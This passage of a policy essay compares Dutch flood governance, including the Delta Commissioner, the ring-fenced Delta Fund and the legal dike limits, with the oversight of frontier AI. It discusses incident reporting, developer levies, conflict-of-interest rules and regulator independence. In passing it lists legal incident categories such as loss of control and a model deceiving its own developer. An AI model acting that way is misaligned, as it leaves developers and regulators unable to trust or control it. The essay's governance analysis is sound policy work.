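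Neither law would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Its other categories, such as a model deceiving its own developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk, don't fit a break-in at a statistics portal very well either. If SB 53 had applied, its 15-day limit would have run out on 27 August at the latest, two weeks before the company's email, because OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. The report would still have gone to an office in California. The EU's definition centres on serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or rights, and the victim was outside the EU.

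The AI Act's counterpart to the Signal Group is a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. Unlike the Signal Group, the panel has a basis in law, and its alerts allow the Commission to use its powers to investigate. But the Commission doesn't have to use those powers, and Dutch signals were weak because nobody had to act on them. A small amendment requiring the Commission to reply in writing within, say, two weeks would help.

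A more ambitious change would copy the two legal limits for dikes. A company's own trigger could serve as the signal value, at which the company must notify the authorities and start preparing safeguards. The law would set a second limit, beyond which nobody may use or release the model without permission. Companies could revise their triggers as they learned more, but only the government could change the legal limit.

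The obstacle is that governments have not yet defined the second limit. In June 2026 a Dutch parliamentary committee asked at what point the state would stop AI development or regulate it further (Aerdts (2026), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). Five months later, the first of the British committee's ten gaps was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. Dutch engineers and economists could derive a flood standard from the value of what a dike protects and the chance of dying in a flood. Nobody can yet calculate the yearly chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, so the first legal limits for AI would have to be rough and easy to revise. A capability test that triggers a ban on releasing a model's weights is a more realistic start than a probability threshold.

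### A levy on developers

Congress allocates the American center $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the center needed.

These sums are tiny compared with the Delta Fund's 1.9 billion euros, but that fund pays for flood defences that no one but the Dutch state would build and maintain. AI companies can pay for their own safeguards, and a law can make them do so. An AI fund would mainly have to pay for independent knowledge, which means skilled testers, computing power, secure rooms and people who can respond to an incident at night. The case for ring-fencing this money is the same as the case for ring-fencing money for river gauges.

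Either taxpayers or the companies could pay. The second Delta Committee wanted those who gain from building in low-lying areas to bear the costs, and a levy on AI developers would follow the same principle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long charged the companies it regulates. For fiscal year 2024, it had to recover more than four fifths of its budget of about $944 million from them. Each operating reactor paid a yearly fee of more than $5 million, and applicants paid $317 for every hour that staff spent on their case.

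Raising $100 million for AI in this way would not be hard. Five companies could pay $20 million each. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise the same amount if the companies covered earned $100 billion in total, and a company just above California's revenue threshold would pay about $500,000. Revenue is easy to verify, but a levy on it would miss a developer that keeps a powerful model for internal use. Training compute is closer to the source of the risk, but companies know how much they use far better than any tax office does, and more efficient training would shrink the tax base. The least bad option might be a fixed fee for each developer plus a charge for each model tested.

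When a regulator charges by the hour, more careful work costs the applicant more, which gives companies a reason to lobby for less of it. In 2024 Congress cut the hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs. There were decent arguments for the cut, since new firms struggled to pay, but it shows that fees are as open to politics as taxes.

Fees also don't free a regulator from the yearly budget. Congress still decides how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may spend, just as the Dutch parliament votes on the Delta Fund. To protect an AI fund better, the law would have to fix the levy rate, send the proceeds straight to the fund and let unspent money carry over. Parliament could still change the law, but only openly. The water boards have even more protection because they set their own taxes and answer to their own voters, but it's hard to imagine an electorate for an AI board.

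### Keeping the office apart from the companies

The Delta Act bars the commissioner from other posts in his field. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover more, because someone who holds shares in an AI company, advises one for a fee or has agreed to join one next year has a conflict of interest without holding a second post. The ban should therefore include shares and options. Unlike the Dutch rule, it should also continue for a year or two after the appointment ends.

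Strict limits on industry ties would rule out some good candidates. The British committee attributes the AI Security Institute's success partly to its access to talent, and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A strict rule for the head and a looser one for technical staff would probably lose fewer good candidates than one rule for everybody. The looser rule would require disclosure and bar staff from working on a former employer's models.

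Anthropic has tried to insulate its governance somewhat from financial interests. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through a special class of stock that only the trust holds. The trustees themselves may not directly hold company stock. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

The trust has a power that the Delta Commissioner lacks. It can appoint directors, who could refuse a risky release even if shareholders objected. But its job is to protect the company's mission from investors, which is different from protecting the public from the company. It has no duty to advise parliament or publish its disagreements with management, and outsiders can't make it use its power. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the trust's role under the policy was to be consulted, and it may have agreed for good reasons. Such a trust can supplement a public office,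 but a regulator can hardly rely on it.

### If other countries do not follow

The most common objection to binding rules is that AI companies compete across borders. The argument is that smaller countries can't impose such rules if the United States won't, and that China would catch up if the United States did. In September 2026 President Trump backed self-regulation by the industry and pledged to preserve the American lead over China (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026)). ABC News reports that he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and that his administration didn't say how it would monitor them. The White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

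Flood policy is only a partial guide here, because a dike protects the people behind it whatever the neighbours do, while a limit on one country's AI developers may move the work elsewhere. But the Dutch do depend on other countries along the Rhine, so their planners monitor German dikes. A country can likewise monitor and prepare for foreign models it can't control, especially those with published weights. The British committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these.

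The objection is also much stronger against some measures than others. Pausing training could make a company lose its lead, but reporting a break-in within 15 days would not. A yearly public report, a right to test models and a protected budget for testers cost little compared with what these companies spend. A country could adopt all of these alone and leave heavier restrictions, such as a pause, for an agreement with others. The British committee is already collecting evidence for a global convention, which it hopes Britain can secure while it holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

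### Governments with interests of their own

Almost everyone, including the Dutch minister, wants the dikes to hold. Governments have more mixed motives about AI, because they buy it, use it in their armed forces and hope to tax the profits from it.

The American government's dispute with Anthropic shows how badly this can go. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in an early ruling in March 2026 a federal judge in California found that the government was likely retaliating against the company for its speech. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, but a safety authority would want a company to keep that ability so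 that it could restrict a model that misbehaved.

An AI commissioner who worked "under the direct responsibility of the minister", in the words of the Delta Act, would be in an awkward position in such a dispute. The minister could use confidential safety data to punish a company, or suppress findings about one the government liked. This is a good reason not to copy that clause, and the Netherlands has other models. The lower house appoints the national ombudsman for six years and nominates the members of the court of audit, who serve until retirement. An AI commissioner appointed in a similar way could criticise the government's use of AI as well as the companies. The law should also forbid ministries from using information collected for safety when they deal with AI companies as customers.

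If parliament appointed the watchdog, the office would lose some influence. The Delta Commissioner has a route to the council of ministers partly because he works for the government, and a parliamentary appointee would hear about decisions later. That loss seems acceptable when the government is one of the parties being watched.

### Why not copy nuclear or aviation regulation?

One could argue that other industries in which private companies create public risks, and regulators deal with them, are a more direct comparison for frontier AI than dikes. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts a reactor. An aircraft maker has to show that a new type of aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. ABC News contrasts AI with cars, which a federal agency crash-tests before publishing the results.

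The sceptic is right on the central point that when a company creates the risk, somebody needs the power to say no, and the Delta Commissioner can't supply that power. Aviation also has better ways of learning from failure than Dutch water policy. Investigators who are separate from the regulator examine accidents, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA. The AI bodies could copy both practices with few changes.

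But these regulators developed to oversee products that stay the same after approval and fail in ways engineers largely understand. Even then, expertise can shift from the regulator to the companies. The US aviation regulator left much of the checking of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people. Legal protections for a regulator's independence can also fail. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve fixed five-year terms, and the law lists the grounds for removing them, yet in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, four years before his term ended and without stating a cause.

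A licensing authority also has a narrower task than the Delta Commissioner. It judges individual reactors or aircraft, and doesn't have to assess every year whether the country is preparing fast enough for conditions a decade away. Someone has to make that assessment for AI, because no single licence application will prompt slow preparations such as training inspectors. In the policy note *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, the Dutch MP Dassen complains that AI develops far faster than laws and institutions can follow. A licensing body would handle the models, and a commissioner would press the government about that gap. If a country can fund only one, it should start with the licensing body.

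### What could carry over

The table shows how these judgments apply to the parts of the Dutch design, assuming a regulator with binding powers exists alongside the commissioner.

| Dutch feature | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly report to parliament, with the government's written response | As it is | It depends only on government and parliament, and makes a refusal visible |
| Unspent money stays in the fund | As it is | Testing contracts and secure facilities can run late, as dikes do |
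| Office with a long term, created by law | With changes | It needs grounds for dismissal and an appointment outside the cabinet's control |
| Ban on outside posts | With changes | It must cover shares and options, and continue after the appointment |
| Right to information | With changes | It must reach companies, and they must report serious incidents unasked |
| Ring-fenced fund | With changes | A levy can fill it, and it pays for testers while companies pay for safeguards |
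| Signposts and an expert group | With changes | The group needs data from inside companies every quarter, and its alerts need an answer by a deadline |
| Two legal limits for each dike | With changes | Companies can set the early trigger, but the state has to set the outer limit |
| Direct responsibility of one minister | Not at all | The government buys and uses AI, so the office must be free to criticise it |
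| Influence through agreement alone | Not at all | Companies are rivals with their own owners, while Dutch authorities share a public task |
| Main decisions reviewed every six years | Not at all | Models change too much within a single year |
| Measures planned 18 years ahead | Not at all | Nobody can list useful AI measures for the 2040s |
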